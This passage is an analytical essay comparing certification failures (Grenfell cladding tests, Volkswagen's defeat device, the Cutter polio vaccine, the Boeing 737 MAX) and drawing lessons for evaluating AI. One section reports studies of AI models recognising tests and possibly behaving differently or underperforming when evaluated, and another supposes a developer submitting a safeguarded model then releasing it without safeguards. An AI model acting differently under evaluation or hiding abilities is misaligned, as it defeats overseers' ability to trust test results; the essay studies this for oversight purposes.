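For buildings over 18 metres tall, the guidance gave builders two main ways to show that insulation was acceptable. They could use a material that hardly burned, or rely on a pass in BS 8414, BRE's large-scale test on a mock-up of the complete wall. A pass applied only to the exact combination of materials tested, because the panels, gaps and insulation affect one another in a fire.

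Foam insulation could not meet the first requirement. Kingspan passed the large-scale test with one wall design in 2005 and then marketed its K15 foam as suitable for tall buildings in general, according to Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding*. Its rival Celotex, owned by the French group Saint-Gobain, wanted a share of that market and renamed its existing FR5000 foam board RS5000.

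On 14 February 2014 BRE set fire to a rig with 100 mm of Celotex's foam behind 8 mm fibre-cement panels. BRE stopped the test after 26 minutes, when flames rose over the top of the rig. Phil Clark, who managed BRE's test hall, told Celotex's product manager, Jonathan Roper, that he had "seen worse". The inquiry found that Clark also discussed how Celotex might change the design.

For its second attempt, Celotex used 12 mm panels. It also added 6 mm boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, at the top of the rig and over a row of temperature sensors that would help decide the result. The boards made the temperature there less likely to exceed the 600°C limit. Celotex hid them behind thinner red panels, which formed a distinctive band on the finished rig. The rig passed the test on 2 May 2014.

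Clark denied knowing about the extra boards, but the inquiry did not believe him. He had signed for the thinner panels, which had no other sensible purpose, and his own head camera recorded Roper saying during the test that it was "a shame" they had put a board behind one. The inquiry found no evidence that Clark stood to gain personally. It concluded that BRE had become too close to its clients over the years and had sacrificed its independence to stay financially secure. BRE had never trained Clark to recognise improper advice to a client.

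Clark left the magnesium oxide boards out of his report on the test, although one photograph plainly showed them. Celotex asked BRE to remove the photograph, giving a false reason, but later dropped the request because it feared BRE would also correct the text. Two BRE reviewers approved the report without asking about the white layer in the picture. Celotex then gave customers a shortened version with no photographs. When a colleague told Roper's successor about the boards, she wrote "WTF?" on her copy of the full report but alerted no one.

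The sensors may well have given accurate readings, but BRE and Celotex misdescribed the wall that was tested. An AI developer could do something similar by submitting a model with extra safeguards and then releasing it without them. An evaluator who reported only the score would help mislead the public.

### From test report to tower

Celotex also wanted a certificate from Local Authority Building Control (LABC), a private body representing councils' building inspectors. Inspectors did not have to accept LABC's certificates, but LABC advertised them as a "fast track" through the approval process.

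Celotex proposed the wording. LABC's assessor adopted it in a draft before seeing BRE's classification report, and four colleagues voted to approve the product without seeing the report either. When it arrived, the assessor noticed that it covered only the wall BRE had tested and asked whether the certificate should be limited in the same way. LABC's manager agreed that it should, but on 21 August 2014 LABC issued a certificate that described RS5000 as acceptable above 18 metres on any non-combustible backing. LABC had copied the sentence from Roper's email, including his typing error.

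Six days later Celotex sent the certificate and the shortened test report to Harley, the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower. LABC published a more careful version of the certificate in September 2015, long after the first orders for the tower. Even a pass obtained honestly would not have covered Grenfell, because the tower's outer panels were very different from those on the test rig.

| Layer | Wall that passed in May 2014 | Wall Celotex described to customers | Wall at Grenfell Tower |
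|---|---|---|---|
| Outer panels | 12 mm fibre cement, with 8 mm at two levels | 12 mm fibre cement | Aluminium with a polyethylene core |
| Extra magnesium oxide boards | 6 mm, at two levels | None | None |
| Insulation | Celotex foam | Celotex foam | Mostly Celotex foam, with a little Kingspan K15 |

The National House Building Council (NHBC) was harder to persuade. It insured most new homes in Britain and ran the largest private building-inspection business in England and Wales. In June 2014 its staff suspected that Celotex had over-engineered the rig, and by January 2015 Celotex knew that NHBC would not accept its test data. But NHBC also had to keep builders happy, and in July 2016 it announced that it would accept some common types of wall containing RS5000 or K15 without a separate assessment of each building. One of these types had aluminium composite panels, which had never been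 tested at large scale with either foam.

The local council, not NHBC, inspected Grenfell. Its building control officer issued the completion certificate on 7 July 2016, the day NHBC presented its new guidance. Working for a public body was evidently not enough to make an inspector effective. The inquiry found that council departments were short of resources and that their staff varied in competence.

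### The panels and the British Board of Agrément

Arconic, the French company that made Grenfell's outer panels, got its certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), one of Britain's leading certifiers of building products. Installers could rivet the panels flat to a frame or hang them on rails, folded into "cassettes". Arconic had commissioned fire tests of both forms in France in 2004. The BBA never asked for tests of the cassettes, the form used at Grenfell. It also had no evidence that the version with an ordinary polyethylene core met Class 0. In January 2008, after negotiating the text with Arconic, it nevertheless certified that the panels "could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface".

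By early 2014 Arconic held certificates that put the cassettes in European Class E, far below the Class B that British officials had treated as comparable to Class 0. Its contract required it to give the BBA such information. When the BBA reviewed the certificate between 2013 and 2015, Arconic ignored its requests, and the BBA left the certificate in place. According to The Independent, Arconic denies misleading any certification body, customer or the public.

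The BBA was just as accommodating to Kingspan. In 2008 it certified K15 as Class 0 without any test data for the product. It also advised designers to consult Kingspan before using K15 above 18 metres, which in effect left that decision to the manufacturer.

The inquiry accepted that dishonest manufacturers had deceived the BBA and LABC, but thought that rigorous procedures would have protected the BBA. It also thought the BBA had probably failed to manage its conflict of interest in other cases, because the conflict was built into its business. That is plausible, but the inquiry looked closely at only two BBA-certified products, chosen for their connection with the fire, so it could not tell how often the BBA got things right.

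### UKAS as a check on the certifiers

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredited both BRE and the BBA. It is a not-for-profit company that the government has appointed as the only national accreditation body. It gets most of its income from fees paid by the organisations it assesses.

On paper, UKAS's checks resembled the safeguards that Kalkar and colleagues propose for AI evaluators. It visited each organisation every year and aimed to examine each of that organisation's activities at least once every four years. But it has a record of watching only one BS 8414 test between 2008 and 2016, and that was in 2016. In the same period it assessed the BBA's work on walls and cladding once, in 2009. It rarely arrived unannounced, and it relied on organisations to report their own serious mistakes. The BBA discovered one in its K15 certificate in 2014 and did not report it.

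UKAS was still lenient after the fire. It sent a former BBA employee to lead its review of the BBA, which produced almost no significant criticism. In 2021 a UKAS assessor criticised BRE's record-keeping and internal audits. BRE objected, and UKAS replaced the report with a milder one without consulting the assessor. It later withdrew that version too, although the same assessor made many adverse findings at the next routine visit.

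UKAS's strongest sanction was to suspend or withdraw accreditation, which was voluntary. Suspending BRE would have been especially awkward while no other British laboratory could run the test.

### Should the regulator certify products itself?

The inquiry wanted a single construction regulator to take over the testing and certification of building products. It argued that a private certifier has to attract manufacturers as customers while protecting people who rely on its certificates, and that the BBA had let the need for customers undermine that protection. Voluntary accreditation could not give the public confidence that certifiers were free from commercial pressure. The inquiry also blamed fragmentation, since the government wrote the rules, BRE advised when asked, certifiers approved products and inspectors approved buildings, but nobody made sure the whole system worked.

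The regulator's certificates would include all the supporting test results, and manufacturers would have to hand over each product's full testing history. Under those rules, Celotex would have had to disclose its failed test of February 2014, and customers would have been shown the photograph of the hidden boards. The inquiry did not propose banning private certificates, but it expected the regulator's to become "pre-eminent in the market".

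The UK government rejected this part of the plan in February 2025. Its response, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025), said that testing and certifying products "would create a new conflict of interest within the regulator". Inside Housing's *Government to introduce new single construction regulator* explains that the body that tested products would also judge whether the testing was adequate. If the regulator had certified RS5000 and then heard NHBC's doubts, it would have had to admit its own mistake to act on them, perhaps after builders had put the foam on hundreds of towers. Withdrawing a private firm's certificate would be much less embarrassing for the regulator.

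The unpublished 2001 test lends this objection some support, since the department had a strong reason to avoid discovering that its guidance was unsafe. But the objection is to having one body do both jobs, which the government could have avoided by setting up a public laboratory separate from the regulator, much as BRE once was. BRE's silence after Knowsley Heights suggests that such a laboratory would need a duty to publish its findings. Drug regulators also approve products and police them afterwards, and few people think drug companies should instead hire private firms to approve their medicines.

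A stronger, practical argument for the government's position is that a new public certifier would have to recruit scarce fire specialists and might create a long queue, as happened when the EU tightened its rules for notified bodies. The government does not seem to have relied on this argument.

The UK government rejected the Grenfell inquiry's recommendation on certification and proposes to license private certifiers instead. According to its *Progress report September 2026* (2026), certifiers would need a licence from the national regulator and would have to follow a statutory code requiring independence from commercial interests. The regulator could oversee the whole process, demand test information and take enforcement action, and UKAS would have a stronger role. This would fix two of UKAS's main weaknesses, its lack of enforcement powers and the voluntary nature of accreditation. But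 manufacturers would apparently still choose and pay their certifiers, which is the conflict that troubled the inquiry most. The Construction Index's *Rayner rejects Grenfell inquiry's certification recommendation* called the decision a "reprieve" for BRE and the BBA.

Nine years after the fire, most of this remains a plan. The government published a white paper on construction products in February 2026 and closed its consultation in May, but had not published its response by September. It had made the Building Safety Regulator, which oversees high-rise buildings, a separate public body that will form the basis of the single regulator, but it still needed Parliament to pass a law. CIAT (2025), the professional body for architectural technologists, reported that the single regulator was not expected before 2028.

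Prosecutors have not yet decided whether to charge anyone over the fire. The Metropolitan Police has asked them to consider charging 54 people and 20 companies and organisations, according to Scottish Construction Now's *Police submit Grenfell investigation file to Crown Prosecution Service*. Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) reports that the organisations include the local council and the housing ministry, which is also designing the new system for certifying products.

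## Volkswagen's emissions fraud: paid type approval and government laboratories

Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly until the test was over. Unlike Celotex, which passed its fire test by adding boards to a wall that it never intended to sell, Volkswagen sold the same cars that it submitted for testing. The company put the software in 11 million cars worldwide, about 590,000 of them in the United States. Testers chosen and paid by manufacturers failed to catch it in Europe, and two government agencies with their own laboratories passed the cars for years in the United States.

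### Type approval in Europe and the United States

Governments cannot test every new car, so they grant *type approval*, which is permission to sell a model after tests on sample vehicles. Each EU country had an authority that granted these approvals, and an approval from one country was valid in all the others. Transport & Environment (2016), a campaign group, points out that a manufacturer could apply to any of the 28 authorities. The authority usually left the testing to an approved "technical service", often a TÜV company. The manufacturer chose and paid the technical service.

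A European Parliament inquiry found that most tests took place in the manufacturers' own laboratories, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). A manufacturer could rehearse a test many times before inviting the technical service to the final run. The authorities and technical services did only the minimum checks the law required, and they earned a significant part of their revenue from the fees. EU law had banned emissions cheating by software since 2007, but none of the four national authorities that attended one round of the inquiry's hearings had enforced the ban, according to Transport & Environment.

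The American system looked laxer on paper. Manufacturers tested their own cars without an outside witness and sent the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which issued a certificate for each group of cars and model year. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issued its own certificates for cars sold in that state. But the government could repeat the tests, and it repeated about 15 per cent of them, choosing some at random and others because they seemed risky.

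Manufacturers also had to test cars after production, and the EPA checked a few dozen cars a year at its laboratory in Michigan. Yacobucci (2015) told Congress in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that neither programme found a problem with Volkswagen's diesels. Random rechecks can expose an auditor who invents results, but Volkswagen's results were real, and a government technician who repeated the standard test would have got a clean result too.

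### How the defeat device worked

Diesel engines produce a lot of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog. Adjusting the engine to make less NOx tends to increase soot and fuel consumption. The EPA cut the permitted NOx by more than 90 per cent for cars from 2007 onwards. Volkswagen's engine supervisors realised they could not meet the new limit with a diesel car that enough Americans would buy, and decided to cheat, according to the statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice in 2017.

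A standard emissions test uses a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds so that laboratories can compare their results. Volkswagen's software checked for signs of that schedule. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's list of what the software monitored, including steering wheel position, vehicle speed, engine running time and air pressure. If these matched the test, the car used its full emissions controls. Otherwise it switched to a mode in which it could emit 35 times the legal limit.

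US law allowed software to weaken a car's emissions controls for some purposes, for example to protect the car from damage or accident or to help start the engine, but the manufacturer had to disclose and justify it. A *defeat device* reduces the controls in normal driving without such a justification. Volkswagen described its emissions technology to the regulators in detail but did not disclose the defeat device.

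Some Volkswagen engineers objected in 2006. A supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was treating ordinary driving as a test, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the defeat device so that cars started in road mode and switched only when the software detected a test. The new version also checked the steering wheel, which isn't turned during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new software in existing cars during maintenance and told their owners that it was an improvement.

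### A university takes the cars on the road

In 2011 the European Commission's own research centre reported that cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory, and others in Europe had similar evidence. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, later published road tests of 15 diesel cars. Most of the European data came from members of the Commission's working group on road testing, according to ICCT (2014).

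The ICCT also wanted measurements from the United States, where NOx limits were stricter. It gave West Virginia University about $69,000 to test three diesel cars, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who worked on the project. The university's team fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them through Californian cities, along motorways and up and down a mountain (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). Two of the cars also took the standard test at CARB's certification laboratory.

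The table gives average NOx emissions in milligrams per kilometre. The legal limit was 43.

| Test | First Volkswagen | Second Volkswagen | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test in CARB's laboratory | 22 | 16 | Not tested |
| Motorway | 614 | 344 | 48 |
| Los Angeles | 989 | 809 | 70 |
| Mountain road | 1,505 | 671 | 409 |
| San Diego | 1,480 | 675 | Not tested |
| San Francisco | Not tested | 815 | 53 |

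The study did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that the two worst cars were Volkswagens. Yacobucci identifies the third as a BMW.

Measurement error could not explain such a gap. When Thompson and colleagues ran the portable equipment alongside the laboratory's instruments on the same car, the NOx readings differed by less than a fifth. The road tests also began with warm engines, which normally emit less NOx than cold ones.

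The study did not prove fraud, though. The BMW emitted almost ten times the limit on the mountain road, so a high reading alone was not evidence of a defeat device. Thompson and colleagues had checked all three cars for faults and found none. They suggested several innocent reasons why the second Volkswagen might have done so much worse than the BMW, such as an undersized catalyst or an attempt to save the urea solution that the car injected into its exhaust to remove NOx. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, was doing something similar to save urea in cars with its larger 3.0-litre engines. Its software injected less urea on the road so that the cars could have a smaller urea tank and more room in the boot.

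### From the road tests to the admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the results around March 2014. They formed a task force, which warned a supervisor in April about how large the fines could be. Supervisors then decided to hide the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. For more than a year, the company gave regulators false explanations and supposed repairs.

CARB, working with the EPA, did further tests and asked increasingly specific questions. The university could publish its findings but could not make Volkswagen respond. Volkswagen could hardly ignore the two agencies, because it needed new certificates from both every model year. It admitted cheating on 3 September 2015, according to a letter from the California Air Resources Board (2015). The EPA made the accusation public on 18 September.

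Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the university team, said that the ICCT initiated the discovery, West Virginia University investigated and CARB "carried the torch". He also thought that luck had played a major role. The state laboratories deserve much of the credit for the comparison tests and for pursuing the explanation, but they had been passing these cars since the 2009 models.

Regulators could probably have caught Volkswagen earlier. The EPA had been finding defeat devices since the 1970s, and in 1973 it accused Volkswagen of using them. In 1998 it brought cases against seven makers of heavy-duty engines. But its checks still relied on test conditions that a manufacturer could predict.

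On 25 September 2015 the EPA and CARB told manufacturers that they would add tests for defeat devices. Within six weeks, unfamiliar driving cycles had exposed the 3.0-litre cars as well, which Volkswagen had not mentioned in its first admission. The laboratories had needed less predictable tests more than better equipment. On 19 November Volkswagen told the EPA that all its American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009 had a defeat device, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

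The two systems also punished the company very differently. In the United States, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties (U.S. Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). It also agreed to spend almost $5 billion to reduce NOx pollution and promote electric cars.

By February 2019 no EU country had penalised any manufacturer for breaking the type-approval rules. Germany collected €1 billion from Volkswagen and €800 million from Audi, but for gaining unfair economic advantages and failing to supervise staff. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany, Spain, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom for not penalising Volkswagen under the type-approval rules.

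### Europe's 2018 reform

After the scandal broke, several European governments tested diesel cars on the road. Almost all recent models exceeded the NOx limits by a wide margin, some by a factor of more than ten. Volkswagen was therefore only part of a larger problem, and banning its software would not have solved it.

The EU had already begun to add a road test to type approval. In 2018 it also adopted a regulation on approving and policing cars, and most of its provisions applied from September 2020. The Commission can now test cars itself, order recalls and suspend or withdraw an approval that a national authority has granted. It can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle if no member state has already done so. That maximum is a heavy penalty compared with Volkswagen's American penalties, which came to about $7,300 per car.

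The Commission also gained the power to audit how national authorities approve cars and how they appoint and monitor technical services. Authorities from other countries can take part in these audits. Manufacturers still seem to be free to choose their authority and technical service.

Member states must separate the officials who approve cars from those who check cars already on the market. This reduces the conflict of interest that the UK government cited after Grenfell.

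The required number of checks is small. Each country must inspect one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered, with a minimum of five, and test the emissions of at least a fifth of those it inspects. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the Netherlands could meet this requirement by testing three cars a year for emissions. Approval authorities must also retest some of the models they approved once these are in use, but for France, Spain and Luxembourg this meant only about five models each. The Commission's research centre planned to test another 40 to 50 models a year, slightly more than the EPA had averaged between 2009 and 2013.

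Recognised outside groups can also test cars, and manufacturers must give them the data they need. But a portable measuring system cost around €80,000, more than the ICCT paid for the whole West Virginia study.

The best early evidence of improvement comes from the road test. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had passed it, which meant emitting no more than 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. Diesels built to the two previous standards had averaged about 800 and 450 milligrams. These figures may exaggerate the improvement in everyday driving, because the test excludes aggressive driving and temperatures below −7°C, and manufacturers can design cars to do well under test conditions. The road limit was still more than twice the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams.

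Repairs to older cars achieved less. Volkswagen had recalled more than 8 million vehicles in the EU by September 2018, mostly for software updates. Motoring clubs tested nine recalled cars and found that NOx emissions had fallen by an average of only 25 per cent. The auditors thought that nobody could judge before 2021 what benefits the new checks on cars in use had brought.

### AI models that recognise tests

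Frontier AI models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were from tests. A model's score is roughly the chance that it will rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best, so later models may well do even better.

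In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned, unprompted, about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs on tests for scheming. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model often identified the exact purpose of a test.

A model that recognises a test resembles Volkswagen's software, but a defeat device also changes its behaviour during the test. Li and colleagues measured whether models could identify tests when asked, not whether they acted on that knowledge. There is some reason to worry that models do act on it, because Li and colleagues cite experiments in which the models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals associated with test awareness.

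Volkswagen's engineers also built their device on purpose and knew what the cars really emitted. In AI, test recognition seems to be mostly a by-product of training. An honest developer may still not know how its model behaves when it doesn't detect a test, because the model may recognize the developer's own tests as well as a certifier's. Large fines might have deterred Volkswagen, but they can't make a developer disclose behavior it doesn't know about.

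A defeat device always makes the product look better. An AI model that detects a test might behave unusually well, or hide a dangerous ability by underperforming. It might also behave worse than usual because its actions seem to have no real consequences. An evaluator who knows that a model has detected the test therefore doesn't know which way to correct the result.

The solution that worked for cars would also be harder to apply to AI. Volkswagen's software relied on a few fixed clues, so an unfamiliar driving cycle could defeat it. The models in Li and colleagues' study, however, recognised many kinds of test. A car emits NOx on every ordinary journey, where anyone with the right instrument can measure it. Evaluators can study records of an AI model's use if the developer shares them, but most of those records will not exist until after release. The behaviour that matters most, such as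 helping someone make a biological weapon, may be too rare to appear in them.

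## Failures of state certification: the Cutter polio vaccine and the Boeing 737 MAX

State agencies don't have to fear losing clients, as TÜV SÜD did at Brumadinho, but they have also made serious mistakes. In 1955 the US government's Laboratory of Biologics Control cleared polio vaccine that contained live virus. In 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

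### Six licences in one day

Manufacturers made Jonas Salk's polio vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde, so that it would produce immunity without causing the disease. On 12 April 1955, Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan announced that a large field trial had succeeded. The government licensed six manufacturers the same day, and the Laboratory of Biologics Control, part of the National Institutes of Health, had released the first 13 lots by the next day.

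Months of preparation made the licensing decision less reckless than it sounds. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), the laboratory had sent manufacturers draft requirements in May 1954, inspected all six factories and started collecting records and samples in January 1955. Outside consultants read Francis's report on 12 April and unanimously supported licensing.

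But the trial had been much stricter than the system that replaced it. Every lot used in the trial had to pass safety tests at the manufacturer's laboratory, Salk's and the government's. Two of the first six lots failed the government's tests, and two more failed the manufacturers' own. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity that ran the trial, then used vaccine from only the two largest producers, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in Berkeley, California, had made lots that passed, but no child in the trial received them. So although the trial was good evidence for Salk's vaccine, it provided very little evidence about Cutter's ability to make it.

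After the vaccine was licensed, the laboratory released most lots after reading the manufacturer's account of how it had made and tested them. The laboratory tested about half the lots for live virus in tissue cultures and completed monkey tests on only six.

The manufacturers' records covered only the lots that a company wanted to sell, not those it had thrown away. If a company found live virus in every second lot, discarded those lots and submitted the rest, each set of records would look fine even though the process was unreliable. Something like this was happening in 1955. When officials saw the manufacturers' full experience, they learned that live virus had "not infrequently" turned up after the formaldehyde should have killed it all. An AI developer could mislead a state laboratory in the same way by submitting its final safety test without the earlier failed ones.

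Testing the finished vaccine could not make up for an unreliable process. If a lot of 100,000 one-millilitre doses averaged one live virus particle per litre, it would contain about 100 live particles, most of them in different children's doses, yet a tester who examined 100 millilitres would have about a 90 per cent chance (e^−0.1) of finding none. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor 2006), a review of Paul Offit's history of the affair, lists the manufacturers' incomplete understanding of how to inactivate the virus among several causes of the outbreak.

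### Bernice Eddy's monkeys

The laboratory got a warning in 1954, when Bernice Eddy, a virologist on its staff, found that some monkeys had become paralysed after she inoculated them with the vaccine. She told her superiors, but they didn't stop the programme. The Public Health Service's published calendar of events does not mention her report. It records only that the laboratory had fully tested six production lots by 12 April 1955 and found no live virus in them.

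The laboratory was in a weak position to insist on more tests, even without manufacturers threatening to take their business elsewhere. It was a small unit inside a research institute that mostly did other work, and it suddenly had to judge a new kind of vaccine from six companies at once. The National Foundation had ordered up to 27 million cubic centimetres in August 1954, before anyone knew the trial's results, to keep the manufacturers in production. School clinics were waiting for the vaccine, and polio epidemics usually came in summer. An official who held it back because a few monkeys got sick would have had to answer to parents whose children caught polio in the meantime.

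### The outbreak and the recall

On 25 April the Public Health Service heard about a child in Chicago who had become paralysed about a week after receiving Cutter's vaccine. Five more reports arrived from California the next day. To find out whether these cases were coincidences, officials compared the number of cases among children vaccinated in the National Foundation's school clinics with the number expected from the previous five years.

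| Manufacturer | Children vaccinated | Expected cases | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter | 309,000 | 5 | 35 |
| Eli Lilly | 2,514,000 | 24 | 29 |
| Parke Davis | 834,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Pitman-Moore | 411,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Wyeth | 776,000 | 2 | 11 |

The expected numbers are rough, because polio varied widely from year to year, but Cutter's excess is far too large to dismiss. The pattern of illness was even stronger evidence. Paralysis began in the injected limb in 43 of the 55 Cutter cases with complete records, but in only one of ten Lilly cases. Wyeth's figures also looked suspicious, and the company withdrew the rest of one lot, so the problem probably wasn't confined to one careless manufacturer.

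The early count of 59 paralysed vaccine recipients was much too low. DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation*, a page for American schools, estimates that the vaccine infected 200,000 people, paralysed about 164 and killed 10. *Vaccine Hesitancy* also reports 10 deaths, but says that 120,000 children received live virus and 200 people were permanently disabled. Infections can only be estimated because most people who catch polio have no symptoms. *The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963) attributed more than 250 cases of polio to Cutter's vaccine. The victims included parents and siblings who had caught the virus from a vaccinated child.

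The government acted quickly once it saw the danger. On 27 April Surgeon General Leonard Scheele asked Cutter to recall all its vaccine, and within an hour the company had contacted its distributors. Scheele did not formally order the recall, but Cutter could hardly refuse a request from the agency that licensed it. The laboratory stopped approving new lots on 30 April. On 7 May Scheele advised doctors to suspend all polio vaccination while scientists inspected the factories one by one.

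The delay also left many children unvaccinated. Time's *Cutter Verdict* reported that 6.5 million children had received the vaccine instead of the planned 20 million. Some of those who missed it presumably caught polio that summer.

### A rebuilt laboratory and the testing of each lot

On 26 May the government adopted stricter tests. Manufacturers had to take samples in a uniform way and test for live virus at two critical stages. One of the new tests used vaccine from the final containers. In June the laboratory became the Division of Biologics Standards, a separate part of the National Institutes of Health with more staff and better facilities. By July it had assigned a scientist to each of the six factories.

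The new division did not plan to repeat every manufacturer's test. The Public Health Service argued that repetition added little safety, and that watching production and finding out what the tests could detect would be more useful. For instance, nobody yet knew how long a tissue culture needed before a tester could be sure it contained no virus. This plan was a sensible use of scarce scientists, because a small sample could easily miss the virus.

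Governments still control the release of individual vaccine lots. The Food and Drug Administration took over the division's work in 1972. It can require a manufacturer to submit samples and test records for each lot, and forbid distribution until the agency releases the lot. EU countries can require a state laboratory to test each batch before sale. These checks go further than UL's factory visits.

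### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The Laboratory of Biologics Control did too little of its own testing of Cutter's polio vaccine. The FAA had formally delegated much of its certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing.

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private individuals. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to check designs, tests and documents on the agency's behalf. Boeing's representatives therefore worked for the company whose aircraft they were approving. Governments also delegate ship surveys to classification societies, but a society is at least a separate company from the shipowner.

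The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91.

In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing. Most aviation authorities delegate such work, and the panel thought even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. But the FAA office that supervised Boeing had only 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that did the delegated work. The FAA office also had to make the certification decisions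 it had not delegated, and some of its engineers had little experience.

Boeing's representatives had good reason to be wary of upsetting their managers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing's procedures also told them to try to resolve problems inside the company before going to the FAA's experts. An employee who refuses an employer may lose a career, whereas an outside certifier that refuses a client loses that contract but has other clients.

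The regulator that certified the 737 MAX was public, but many of the people doing its work had a stronger private conflict of interest than a classification surveyor has. Counting the case simply as a failure of public certification would therefore be unfair.

### A small software function becomes a dangerous one

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, and in some conditions they made the aircraft's nose tend to rise. If the nose rises too far, the aircraft can stall, meaning its wings stop producing enough lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down. MCAS did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, in response to a sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air.

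MCAS originally worked only at high speeds, in conditions that commercial flights rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not then reassess what would happen if the system failed.

The aircraft had two of these angle sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly when nothing was wrong. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker. It used at least two sensors and acted only once each time it was triggered, and pilots could override it just by pulling back on the controls.

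The larger limit mattered because pilots take time to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees. Under the original limit, it would have stopped at 0.6 degrees whatever the pilots did. Under the new limit, it would move the full 2.5 degrees if the crew took ten seconds to respond, and MCAS could then activate again.

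Boeing knew that four seconds might be too short for a pilot to respond. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

But the four-second assumption came from the FAA's own guidance for test flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no research to support it. Part of it dated to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer to respond even when they expected a problem. The FAA could have corrected this guidance without Boeing's help.

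A Lion Air flight in Indonesia nearly crashed on 28 October 2018, when a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log. The next day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed after its crew also struggled against MCAS, killing 157 people.

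### What the FAA did not know or did not grasp

Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft, with options on another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and training. One of the FAA's representatives inside Boeing agreed.

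In March 2016, hours after senior managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. But in January 2021, under an agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training.

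The FAA did have some information about MCAS. Boeing says it told regulators many times that the system now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff observed this during test flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments. Boeing had not updated some of the main certification documents after the redesign. The FAA had at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, but later delegated it to Boeing. The team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

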